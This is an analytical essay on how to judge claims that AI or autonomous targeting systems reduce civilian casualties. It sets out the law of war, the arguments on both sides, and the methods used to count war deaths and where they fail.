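# How to measure whether an autonomous targeting system would reduce civilian harm

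## What exactly is claimed when someone says AI targeting would spare civilians?

Armed forces have had weapons that find their own targets for decades, and more recently they have begun using artificial intelligence to search surveillance data for targets. Officers, engineers and lawyers who favour these systems often argue that fewer civilians would die because machines can distinguish fighters from civilians more reliably than tired, frightened soldiers can. Opponents reply that nobody has shown this. In remarks that Space War reported from United Nations talks in Geneva, Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, called it a "sales pitch" that such systems "are highly accurate and make fewer mistakes than humans". Part of the trouble is that the claim has several meanings, and people on both sides switch between them.

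### From surveillance to strike

Militaries call the steps in an attack the kill chain. David Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) divides it into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck outside a farmhouse (find). Analysts pin down its position (fix) and follow it as it moves (track). Someone then decides whether the truck is a military target, whether to attack it and with which weapon (target). They often use a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian harm the strike may cause. An aircraft fires (engage). Afterwards analysts look at the result (assess), and what they learn about dead or injured civilians becomes part of the evidence for any later comparison.

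Software can take over one of these steps or nearly all of them. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, but a person still approves the attack. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, helped US commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the news site Common Dreams (2026). An autonomous targeting system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but international forums have not agreed on one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

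Autonomous systems in this sense are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could hunt down radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Weapons that pick out people are newer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. These were probably the first deaths of this kind. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets within a preselected area.

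Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on how a military chooses to use it, and that choice can change overnight with no change to the hardware. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, would change how weapons are classified by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

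Decision-support systems and autonomous targeting systems need different tests. A test of a decision-support system should cover both the software and the person who approves its suggestions, since a hurried person may approve nearly everything. With an autonomous targeting system, people choose where, when and against what to release it, but there may be nobody to catch an error after launch. A good result for one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the other. But the published case for sparing civilians is mostly about autonomous weapons, while much of the wartime experience that people cite comes from decision support.

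### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Its main text is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction**: attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. The duty also protects soldiers who clearly surrender, or whom wounds have left unable to defend themselves.
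- **Proportionality**: do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- **Precautions**: take constant care. Do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, and choose the weapon and method that keep civilian harm to a minimum.

The law does not prohibit every attack that kills civilians. Wood (2025) stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an attacker may proceed knowing that civilians will die, so long as the target is military, the harm is as small as the attacker can make it, and the remaining harm is proportionate. Courts also judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, not on the outcome. Because a lawful strike can kill many people and an unlawful one can by luck kill nobody, an argument that a weapon can comply with the law does not establish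 how much it would harm civilians.

### The case for the machine

The best-known version of the argument comes from a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), an article drawn mainly from his book of the year before, starts from how badly soldiers sometimes behave. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. (Mistreatment here meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, without need. The figures do not measure civilian deaths.)

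Arkin argues that robots could do better than human soldiers for six reasons. They don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when the target is uncertain. They can carry sensors that outperform human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls. They can work without fear or anger. They can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin mentions this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots can also combine more information than people can, and do it faster. Finally, robots posted alongside soldiers could watch for abuses and report them.

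The point about self-protection is the strongest of these because it depends least on the robot's perception. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait for an unambiguous sign before it fires. But this only shows what an army could do with a robot. A commander who is short of drones, or who wants to hit more targets, can still set a low threshold for firing. The reasons about sensors and information depend more on perception, and Arkin's own list of unsolved problems includes algorithms that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people can.

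Three years later, Arkin narrowed the claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He expected machines to outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and sooner in wars between states than in counterinsurgency. His own prototype had run only in simulation, and he backed a moratorium until the technology met international standards. The founding statement of the case is therefore a prediction that future machines, in suitable conditions, will follow the laws of war better than human soldiers in comparable circumstances. Machine perception has improved greatly since 2013, and the prediction may well look better now, but it still needs to be tested.

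Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, draws on operational experience and makes broader claims. He argues that more accurate weapons allow smaller warheads, or none at all. When he commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, he had aircrews drop inert bombs on air defences that Iraqi forces had placed close to protected sites. He says automatic target recognition, software that checks sensor data against a definition of the target, could reduce misidentification because stress, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect it. An uncrewed aircraft can also circle for a long time before anyone has to decide whether to strike. He adds that a faster kill chain would end a war sooner, and that large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft might deter war.

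Of the examples here, only the inert bombs have a known result, and that result came from a human commander's decision about a precision weapon. The other claims are forecasts. A weapon that can select targets may still select the wrong ones, so Deptula's argument that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because they can, by definition, select targets fails.

Wood argues that the legal duty of distinction governs attacks, and governs weapons only through the attacks people make with them. This is a reply to critics who say that a machine breaches the duty if it cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. A bomb cannot tell them apart either, so the people who drop it must. In wars between regular armies, much of the task is recognizing objects such as tanks and enemy uniforms. In civil wars, where fighters dress like everyone else, soldiers cannot tell them apart either, so both soldiers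 and machines should hold fire until someone joins in the fighting, for instance by aiming a rifle at friendly troops.

The central example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside and an office building next door. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful then so is the drone, and that the duty of precautions requires using the drone. This conclusion is hard to resist given the numbers, but the numbers are assumptions. A commander who wanted to rely on the argument would have to know how often the drone makes such mistakes in similar buildings, and be sure that the bomb would otherwise be used.

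### The case against

*Myths vs. Fact* (2025), a page on which campaigners for a treaty answer their opponents, states the argument about fear and fatigue fairly before rejecting it. It argues that programming errors, biased data and misread scenes could all lead a machine to target the wrong people, and that a single operator could cause devastation on a large scale. It cites war games at the US research institute RAND in which the pace of autonomous systems contributed to unintended escalation. It adds that a weapon that becomes good at telling people apart also becomes more useful to anyone planning a genocide, a point that supporters seldom address. Apart from the war games, these are claims about what could go wrong, made without error rates, and Arkin's list has no error rates for machines either.

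Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University who studies military targeting, told Nature in March 2026 that there is "no evidence that AI lowers civilian deaths" or leads to fewer mistaken choices of target, and that the opposite may be true, as Common Dreams reports. The statement that evidence is lacking describes the state of research, and one good study would overturn it. At least one later investigation supports it, since *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm. The suggestion that AI makes things worse is a suspicion that needs its own evidence. One reason for the suspicion is speed, and *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) places AI in a long line of technologies that militaries have valued for making the kill chain faster. If targets arrive more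 quickly than people can check them, mistakes that a slower staff would have caught may get through.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were hurt. He grants that software able to combine sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. In close combat on the ground, he would keep the decision with a person. He gives the example of a child crouching by the road, who may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He writes that soldiers infer intent and weigh context, while a computer compares pixels with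 learned patterns, and that more data will not enable it to do what soldiers do.

The story can be used as evidence for either side. An experienced leader with excellent information made the kind of mistake at issue, which is a reason to want better decision support and hardly shows that a machine would have done worse. The argument about judgement concerns how a machine reaches its answer, but one could in principle count how often that answer is wrong and compare it with a platoon leader's record.

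Ramos and Wood disagree about how much of close combat depends on signs a sensor can pick up, such as a raised rifle, and how much depends on reading a person's purpose. Wood concedes that lookouts, people carrying supplies and people who direct mortar fire by phone are hard to detect, and describes a conservative setting that treats them all as civilians until the evidence is conclusive. This setting would protect civilians, but an army under fire from those mortars might not keep it.

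Some opponents would object even to a machine that never made mistakes. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons for the reason given in its title. This objection does not depend on casualty figures, so they cannot be used to answer it.

### Three claims that sound alike

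When the argument does rest on casualties, supporters may be making any of three claims, and Deptula makes all three within a few pages. The classification claim is that the machine makes fewer errors than a person when telling fighters from civilians in the same scene. The strike claim is that an attack with the system harms fewer civilians than the alternative would have in the same situation. The war claim is that the conflict as a whole harms fewer civilians because one side has the system.

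Researchers can test the classification claim without firing a shot, provided somebody knows the true answer for each scene. The strike claim is harder because it is a comparison with a counterfactual, something that would have happened and did not. For a situation *i*, write *Y*ᵢ(system) for the number of civilians killed or injured if the system handles it, and *Y*ᵢ(baseline) for the number under the alternative, usually a strike that people direct. The strike claim is then that, over the situations in which a force uses the system,

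average of [ *Y*ᵢ(system) − *Y*ᵢ(baseline) ] < 0.

For any given situation only one of the two numbers ever comes into existence. If the drone flies, nobody learns what the bomb would have done. The war claim has the same form, with totals for the whole conflict:

*T*(system) < *T*(baseline).

The difficulty is worse here because there is only one war to observe, and the system may change how many strikes there are, how the enemy behaves and how long the fighting lasts.

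How many civilians a system spares depends on the baseline it is compared with. At the midpoints of the ranges in Wood's headquarters example, the bomb would kill 7.5 civilians and the drone 4. The drone therefore spares 3.5 civilians compared with the bomb, but kills 4 more than calling off the attack would. Deptula at one point compares modern precision with unguided artillery barrages, which is an easy standard to beat. Arkin's standard, human soldiers under comparable circumstances, is much harder.

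The headquarters example also shows that the strike claim can hold without good classification. The drone shoots civilians because it mistakes them for soldiers, an error the bomb can't make, yet fewer civilians die than the bomb would have killed. The claim can also fail when classification is good. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes Russian drones that flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, beyond their operators' control, with software trained to find fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Nothing in this account rules out that the software was excellent at recognising fuel canisters.

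The war claim does not follow from fewer casualties per strike either. Suppose that without the system a force carries out 80 strikes, which harm an average of 0.5 civilians each, for a total of 40. With the system the average falls to 0.4, but the force finds targets faster and carries out 100 strikes. The total is still 40, and at 120 strikes it would be 48. The extra strikes also complicate the strike claim. If the force would not otherwise have attacked those targets, their baseline is zero harm, so the system spared nobody in those strikes even though the average fell.

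The war claim could also be true while the strike claim is false. If Deptula is right that speed shortens wars, total civilian harm might fall even though each strike is as deadly as before. It might rise, however, if speed leads to escalation, as in the RAND war games. Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would rather people asked whether present practice is leading to a more violent future than how to make weapons legally compliant. Her question extends the war claim beyond a single war, and testing a classifier provides no direct evidence about it.

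Even for strikes that did happen, the records may lack the information needed for the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* says that the US Department of War, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. Without that information, an analyst cannot separate strikes that used the system from those that did not. The analyst would also need a trustworthy count of the civilians harmed in each group.

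## How are civilian casualties counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

US forces bombed Houthi-held Yemen for seven weeks in spring 2025. The US government accepts that it killed 153 civilians. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, has documented at least 224 deaths, and the Yemen Data Project at least 238, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). Even for this short campaign, the highest figure exceeds the lowest by more than half.

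Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Militaries check whether an allegation matches one of their own strikes, while groups like Airwars start from local reports. Researchers studying the toll of a whole war survey households, or compare several incomplete lists of the dead to estimate how many people are on none of them. All four methods miss some deaths, though not the same ones, and household surveys and list comparisons can seldom link a death to a particular strike.

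### How a military counts

The United States is one of the few countries whose armed forces report publicly on the civilians they kill, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress requires an annual report. The latest, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), covers 2025 and explains the procedure.

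An allegation of civilian harm may come from an aircrew, a journalist, a charity or a resident. Staff at the regional command check that it gives a date, a time, a specific place, and some sign that people were harmed and that US forces may be responsible. They search their records for US operations near that place and time, and if they find none, the case can end there. Otherwise, a unit that took no part in the strike reviews video, intelligence, planning data and outside evidence to decide whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Commanders can order a fuller investigation, or reopen a case when new information emerges.

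Only the military knows which aircraft released which weapon where, and it often has film of the result. Only the military could say which strikes used a particular piece of software. But an attack that nobody reports may never enter its review of civilian casualties, and one reported with a vague location may be rejected early. In the campaign against Islamic State, the US-led coalition first put each allegation through a yes/no checklist, and a single "no" was enough to call it non-credible. Airwars staff, writing for Responsible Statecraft (2022), reviewed 70 cases and found that the coalition had gone beyond the checklist in only seven. In at least 18, it had rejected the claim before Airwars had responded.

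Investigators rarely visit the site of a strike. The Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School examined 228 US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, officials inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. Because the area was contested, the Department of War did neither for the three Yemen strikes in which it accepts that civilians died. Aerial video of a collapsed building may not show how many people were inside.

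Official counts also change over time. On 1 April 2018, US forces struck near El Burr in Somalia, and Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. In 2025, after civil society groups sent in more information, its staff re-examined the footage with new methods and added a teenage boy to the civilian deaths. The annual report that records this change also adds eight deaths from a ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018. In that case investigators did visit the site and speak to witnesses, but the deaths still took eight years to enter the official record.

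### Checking the military's count on the ground

One way to find out how many civilian deaths a military misses is to visit the places it bombed, whether or not anybody has complained. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did this in Iraq for a 2017 New York Times Magazine article. They identified every air strike they could, 103 in all, in three areas that Islamic State had controlled. They interviewed people there, then gave the coordinates and date ranges to coalition analysts to learn which strikes were the coalition's. One in five of the coalition strikes had killed a civilian, according to the passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Those who don’t count and those who can’t count*.

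The coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, as Democracy Now! (2017) reported. The ratio of the two rates is

(1/5) ÷ (1/157) ≈ 31.

Chance doesn't explain this gap. If the 103 strikes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 28%, and even 12% is 19 times the coalition's figure. (An interval made this way contains the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples.) The sample was not random, however. Strikes in three inhabited areas may well have killed civilians more often than strikes on, say, vehicles in the desert, so the factor of 31 is a poor guide to the whole campaign. The sample is still good evidence that the coalition missed most of the harmful strikes in the places Khan and Gopal visited.

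Incomplete strike records are part of the reason. Khan and Gopal (2018) write in *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* that the coalition did not always know where its weapons had landed, although an Air Force captain who assessed allegations told them that it did. Assessors search these records early in the procedure, so an incomplete log can end a well-founded case.

Khan later led a larger New York Times investigation using the Pentagon's own files, which found that officials had dismissed many allegations with hardly any evaluation. Reporters visited a sample of cases, including some the military had already accepted, and found hundreds of deaths missing from the military's count, which then stood at 1,417 for Iraq and Syria. According to The Conversation, the Royal Air Force of Britain, a coalition ally, claimed to have killed or injured 4,617 enemy fighters and killed one civilian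 over roughly the same period in which the coalition acknowledged at least 1,257 civilian deaths. Outside groups put the coalition's toll at between 7,500 and 12,085.

### Recording from local reports

Casualty recorders build their counts from reports of individual incidents. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) describes how the group does this for Gaza. Researchers who read Arabic search local news, social media and official statements for claims that an explosive weapon hurt civilians. They group all accounts of the same time and place into one incident, archive the sources, and locate the site as exactly as the images allow. For each incident they record a minimum and a maximum number of casualties, using the latest figure from each source. They count people under the rubble as dead only once a source says they died. Iraq Body Count, another recorder, sets its maximum more strictly, using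 the highest number that at least two independent sources have published.

Each incident also gets a grade for the quality of the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers US actions since 2007, shows how heavily the total depends on these grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | US forces accept responsibility, or two or more credible sources report harm and US action nearby is likely or confirmed | 37 | 91–167 |
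| Weak | Only one source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or somebody else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |
| All allegations | | 99 | 244–407 |

US forces accept five civilian deaths. Counting only the best-supported incidents gives at least 91, and counting every allegation could give 407. The best-supported incidents are the sensible basis for a count, but a claim from a village with one telephone may have only one source and still be true.

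Recorders miss deaths where nobody can post or publish, and they depend on local sources who may not know whether a neighbour was a fighter, or may prefer not to say. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition in Iraq and Syria, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' assertions were often unsupported by fact. The Department of War argues that outside groups work from incomplete information and lack its planning data and intelligence. That is true, but the objection would be stronger if the department's own investigators visited more sites.

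Airwars' Gaza data can't show on their own what share of strikes harm civilians, because they leave out incidents in which only militants died. They supply the numerator (strikes that hurt civilians) but not the denominator (all strikes). Official totals are an imperfect denominator, because what the coalition counted as one strike varied widely. Airwars' *Methodology* points out that one bomb on one vehicle counted as a strike, and so did dozens of weapons dropped by several aircraft on a compound.

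Military and Airwars counts of the same strikes can differ in either direction. The Department of War accepts that three incidents in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. A strike on a house in Sanaa killed five, strikes on the port of Ras Isa killed 80, and a strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada killed 68. (For Saada, the department's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. The totals follow the table, as does Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).) Airwars had counted more deaths than the military at the port (at least 84) but fewer in Sanaa (three or four).

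The disagreement is mostly about which incidents to count. Airwars lists at least 30 in Yemen. The department accepts three and was still assessing 15 others in February 2026, which leaves at least 12 of Airwars' incidents in neither group. One of the officials who spoke to The Intercept called the department's figures "lowball numbers", which seems unfair for the two large strikes. For the whole campaign, 153 is best read as a minimum that will probably rise, although the team that has to finish the work has shrunk from ten people to one.

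### Asking households

Household surveys can estimate deaths without strike records or newspapers. Interviewers ask a sample of families who has died, and statisticians scale the answers up to the population. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey carried out during the fighting, between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025.

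Their teams interviewed one adult in each of 2,000 households, ten in each of 200 small areas. They couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they looked for families from those places in the tents and shelters further south. Interviewers first listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war, and then asked what had happened to each person. This order makes it harder to add a dead relative from another household, who might then be counted twice. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample matched the prewar population in age, sex, home region and household size, as well as the mix of tents, shelters and houses people were living in at the time of the survey.

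The lists collected in the interviews contained 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. After weighting, the estimate for Gaza was 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. Gaza's health ministry had reported 49,090 for the same period. Each violent death recorded in the interviews represents about 190 deaths on average, so recording ten too many would raise the estimate by about 1,900.

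Several gaps lower the estimate. Families with no surviving adult could not be interviewed. People who had stayed in the closed areas may have died at higher rates, which could add 7% to 27% to the estimate. The researchers also treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Other features could raise the estimate, especially the results of one interview team, which recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Without that team's data, the estimate falls to 64,100.

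Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, made this team central to a letter criticising the study. According to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, they also found in the location data that interviewers kept to main roads, worked outside their assigned areas and covered the same ground more than once. In The Jewish Chronicle, the critics point to two teams whose households were oddly small, averaging 3.7 and 2.8 members against 5.5 in the population, and had few children. Leaving out both teams cuts the estimate by more than a fifth, which they say brings it within the margin of error of the ministry's figure.

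Spagat and colleagues had investigated the team that recorded 100 deaths. It had worked in three shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and in five heavily bombed areas, and its results were the same whether or not a supervisor was present. They conclude that the team was sent by chance to places with many deaths. In an earlier exchange, Spagat (2025) called DellaPergola's criticism "error-laden and internally contradictory".

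The explanation is plausible for the number of deaths. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about roads and assigned areas, because a confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for interviewers who depart from the sampling plan. Even so, the critics' correction would cut the estimate by a fifth, leaving about 60,000 deaths, still well above the ministry's 49,090. Their evidence makes the size of the undercount less certain and gives little support to the idea that the ministry inflated its numbers.

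The wording of a survey's questions can affect the count as much as sampling does. A survey of nearly 2,000 Iraqi households asked about deaths in the household and, separately, about dead brothers and sisters. According to *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, the household answers imply 200,000 violent deaths up to June 2011, and the sibling answers imply 140,000. Counting only household deaths with a death certificate also gives 140,000.

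No such survey could settle an argument about targeting. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* reports that the Iraqi survey recorded 72 violent deaths in the sampled households, and that families named a responsible party for roughly four in five of them. Dividing the 72 deaths by perpetrator, weapon and whether software had picked the target would leave hardly any in each group. Families also would not know whether software had picked the target.

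### Estimating from overlapping lists

Suppose two organisations have each compiled a list of the dead in the same war. The first has 600 names, the second has 500, and 300 names are on both, so the lists cover 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different people. How many of the dead are on neither list?

Treat the second list as a sample of all the dead. Of its 500 names, 300 are also on the first list, which is 60%. If the sample is a fair one, the first list contains 60% of all the dead, and 600 is 60% of 1,000. In general, with *N*₁ names on one list, *N*₂ on the other and *N*₁₂ on both,

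estimated deaths = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂ = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000.

So 200 people are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals that they catch, mark and release. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) list four conditions for it in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*: the population must not change between the two lists, every person must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and names must be matched without error. They add that human populations rarely meet these conditions.

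If the lists are not independent, the formula can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Suppose the true toll is still 1,000 and the lists still have 600 and 500 names, but the second organisation copied some names from the first, so 400 are on both. The formula gives 600 × 500 / 400 = 750. The lists contain 700 different people, so the analyst concludes that 50 are missing, when 300 are. If the second organisation instead looked for people the first had missed, and only 150 names are on both lists, the formula gives 600 × 500 / 150 = 2,000. That is twice the true toll, although the lists together include all but 50 of the dead.

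Yemen is a real example of the first error. The US military got all three of the incidents it accepts from Airwars, so all three are also on Airwars's list. With 3 incidents on the military's list, 30 on Airwars's and 3 on both, the formula gives a total of 30, as if Airwars had missed nothing. That total is unreliable because the overlap shows only that the military read what Airwars sent.

The estimate is also too low when some deaths are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose 500 people die in a city, where each list includes 80% of deaths, and 500 die in the countryside, where each includes 20%. Each list then has 500 names and they share 340, which gives an estimate of 735 instead of 1,000. Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If different spellings hide 50 of the 300 shared names in the first example, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. *Deaths, injuries and detentions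 during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, a study of protest deaths, faced two of these problems. Two of its lists both drew on social media, and perhaps none covered the smaller towns.

A third list helps, because the analyst can then see whether two of the lists share more names than they should. Write *n*₁₀₀ for the number of people only on the first list, *n*₁₁₀ for those on the first and second but not the third, and so on. The number on no list is then

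*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁).

An estimate from three lists can allow any two of them to depend on each other, but it assumes that this dependence is the same for people on the third list as for people who are not on it. The analyst cannot test that assumption with the data, because the test would require the number of people on none of the lists, which is the number the analyst is trying to find.

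Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied the method to the first nine months of the war in Gaza. Their lists came from hospital records, an online survey by the health ministry, and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models, each with a different pattern of dependence among the lists, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's count was then about 37,900. The study's figure of 41% under-reporting means that the count was 41% below the estimate, which is equivalent to the estimate being 70% above the count.

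Elder of Ziyon (2025), a pro-Israel blog, objects that the ministry set up its survey to find names missing from the hospital lists. The small overlap would then be deliberate and the estimate too high, the same error that turned 1,000 deaths into 2,000 above. This is a good objection to a two-list estimate. It is weaker here because the blog assumes the method requires independent lists, and the researchers used models that allow for dependence. But the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of model. Spagat and colleagues note that the intervals of the plausible models range from 47,457, which is still well above the ministry's count, to 88,332.

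A reanalysis that dealt differently with missing ages and other personal details came out somewhat lower. Dulce Rubio and colleagues estimate 59,441 deaths over the same nine months, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. (They put the excess over official statistics at about 26%, which implies an official figure of some 47,000. Against 37,900 the excess would be 57%.)

The ministry's count is 35% too low according to the household survey and 41% too low according to the overlapping lists, although the two sources cover different periods and have different weaknesses. Both estimates could be badly inflated only if two unrelated errors were about the same size. That is possible, but it is more likely that the ministry could not record everyone. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* mentions the suggestion that the ministry exaggerates for political reasons, but notes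 that recent studies found no systematic over-reporting.

### Who counts as a civilian?

None of the Gaza estimates separates civilians from fighters. Spagat and colleagues estimate that the dead included 42,200 women, children and people over 64, and 32,900 men aged 18 to 64. Some of those men were fighters. Interviewers did not ask which, and grieving relatives might not have answered a stranger honestly. Assuming nobody else was a fighter, civilians made up 56% of the dead if all of those men were fighters, and 78% if half of them were.

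Men of fighting age are hard to classify in every count. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that forces treated any such man as a legitimate target if he was seen with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab in a place the US considered supportive of it. If the people who count the dead apply the same rule, they will not record an innocent man killed in those circumstances as a civilian casualty. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The White House eventually disavowed the report.

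The opposite rule is to count everyone whose status is unknown as a civilian. Larry Lewis, of the research organisation CNA, recommended this in a report on drone strikes in Pakistan. He reasoned that analysts should follow the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The lawyer Ryan Goodman disagreed, in Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*. He argued that the presumption is a rule for soldiers before an attack, not evidence of who was hit, and that it is very unlikely that every person of unknown status was a civilian. Goodman also noted that Lewis relied on minimum estimates, which pull the figure down, and saw no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

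Goodman is right about the statistics. If *C* is the number of known civilians among the dead, *U* the number of unknown status and *u* the share of these who were civilians, then

civilian deaths = *C* + *u* × *U*.

Lewis's rule counts everyone of unknown status as a civilian (*u* = 1), while the rule that the newspaper described counts unknown men of fighting age as fighters (*u* = 0). The choice of rule can determine which of two sets of strikes appears less harmful. Suppose that one set kills 30 known civilians and 30 people of unknown status, and another set of the same size kills 40 and 5. With *u* at 0, the first set looks better, by 30 civilian deaths to 40. With *u* at 1, the second looks better, by 45 to 60. An honest analyst would report both results and say that the unknowns leave the ranking undecided. Lewis's rule still has some merit as policy, because a military that counts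 unknowns as fighters has little reason to find out who they were.

Recorders also have to decide who counts as a civilian. Airwars assumes that a victim was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise, and sets its minimum count to zero where sources disagree. The Department of War leaves out civilians who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities. Sometimes the dispute is entirely about whether the dead were civilians, not about how many people died. In 2025, US forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, saying that the boats carried "narcoterrorists". The department counts no civilian deaths from these attacks, while The Intercept counts more than 120.

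Targeting software could make this worse. Suppose a system labels a man as a fighter, a strike kills him, and the reviewers find no evidence of his status except that label. If they accept it, they will record a correct strike even if he was a civilian, and the error will count as evidence of the system's accuracy. A count can test the system only if investigators establish the status of the dead from evidence other than the system's output.

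### When one kind of strike is undercounted more than another

An undercount need not spoil a comparison. If investigators find 60% of the harmful strikes of both kinds, both rates shrink in the same proportion and the safer kind still looks safer. The trouble starts when the share they find differs. For each kind of strike,

recorded rate = true rate × share of harmful strikes that the count catches

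False allegations can distort the result in the same way, but this paragraph leaves them aside. Here is an invented example in which a targeting system makes things worse.

| | Human-directed strikes | Strikes with the system |
|---|---|---|
| All strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that harm civilians | 100 | 120 |
| Share that the count catches | 60% | 40% |
| Harmful strikes on record | 60 | 48 |

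The system raises the true rate of harmful strikes by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, but the recorded rate falls by a fifth, from 6% to 4.8%, because 60% of harmful strikes are recorded without the system and only 40% with it. The records show the wrong direction of change whenever the share of harmful strikes recorded falls by a larger factor than the true rate rises. Here those factors are 60/40 = 1.5 and 12/10 = 1.2. Studying more strikes would not correct the error, because even a million of each kind would give the same wrong result with a narrower margin of error.

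Catch rates could easily differ this much. A new system's strikes are recent, and the cases of El Burr and Al Baghdadi show that deaths can take seven or eight years to reach the official record. The Intercept reports that in May 2026 the head of US Central Command told senators of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. Comparing that record with the one from Iraq would mean comparing a count that has hardly begun with one that reporters and monitors have spent years correcting. A force may also use a new system first in places that investigators cannot reach, or use it to strike faster than its staff can review the results.

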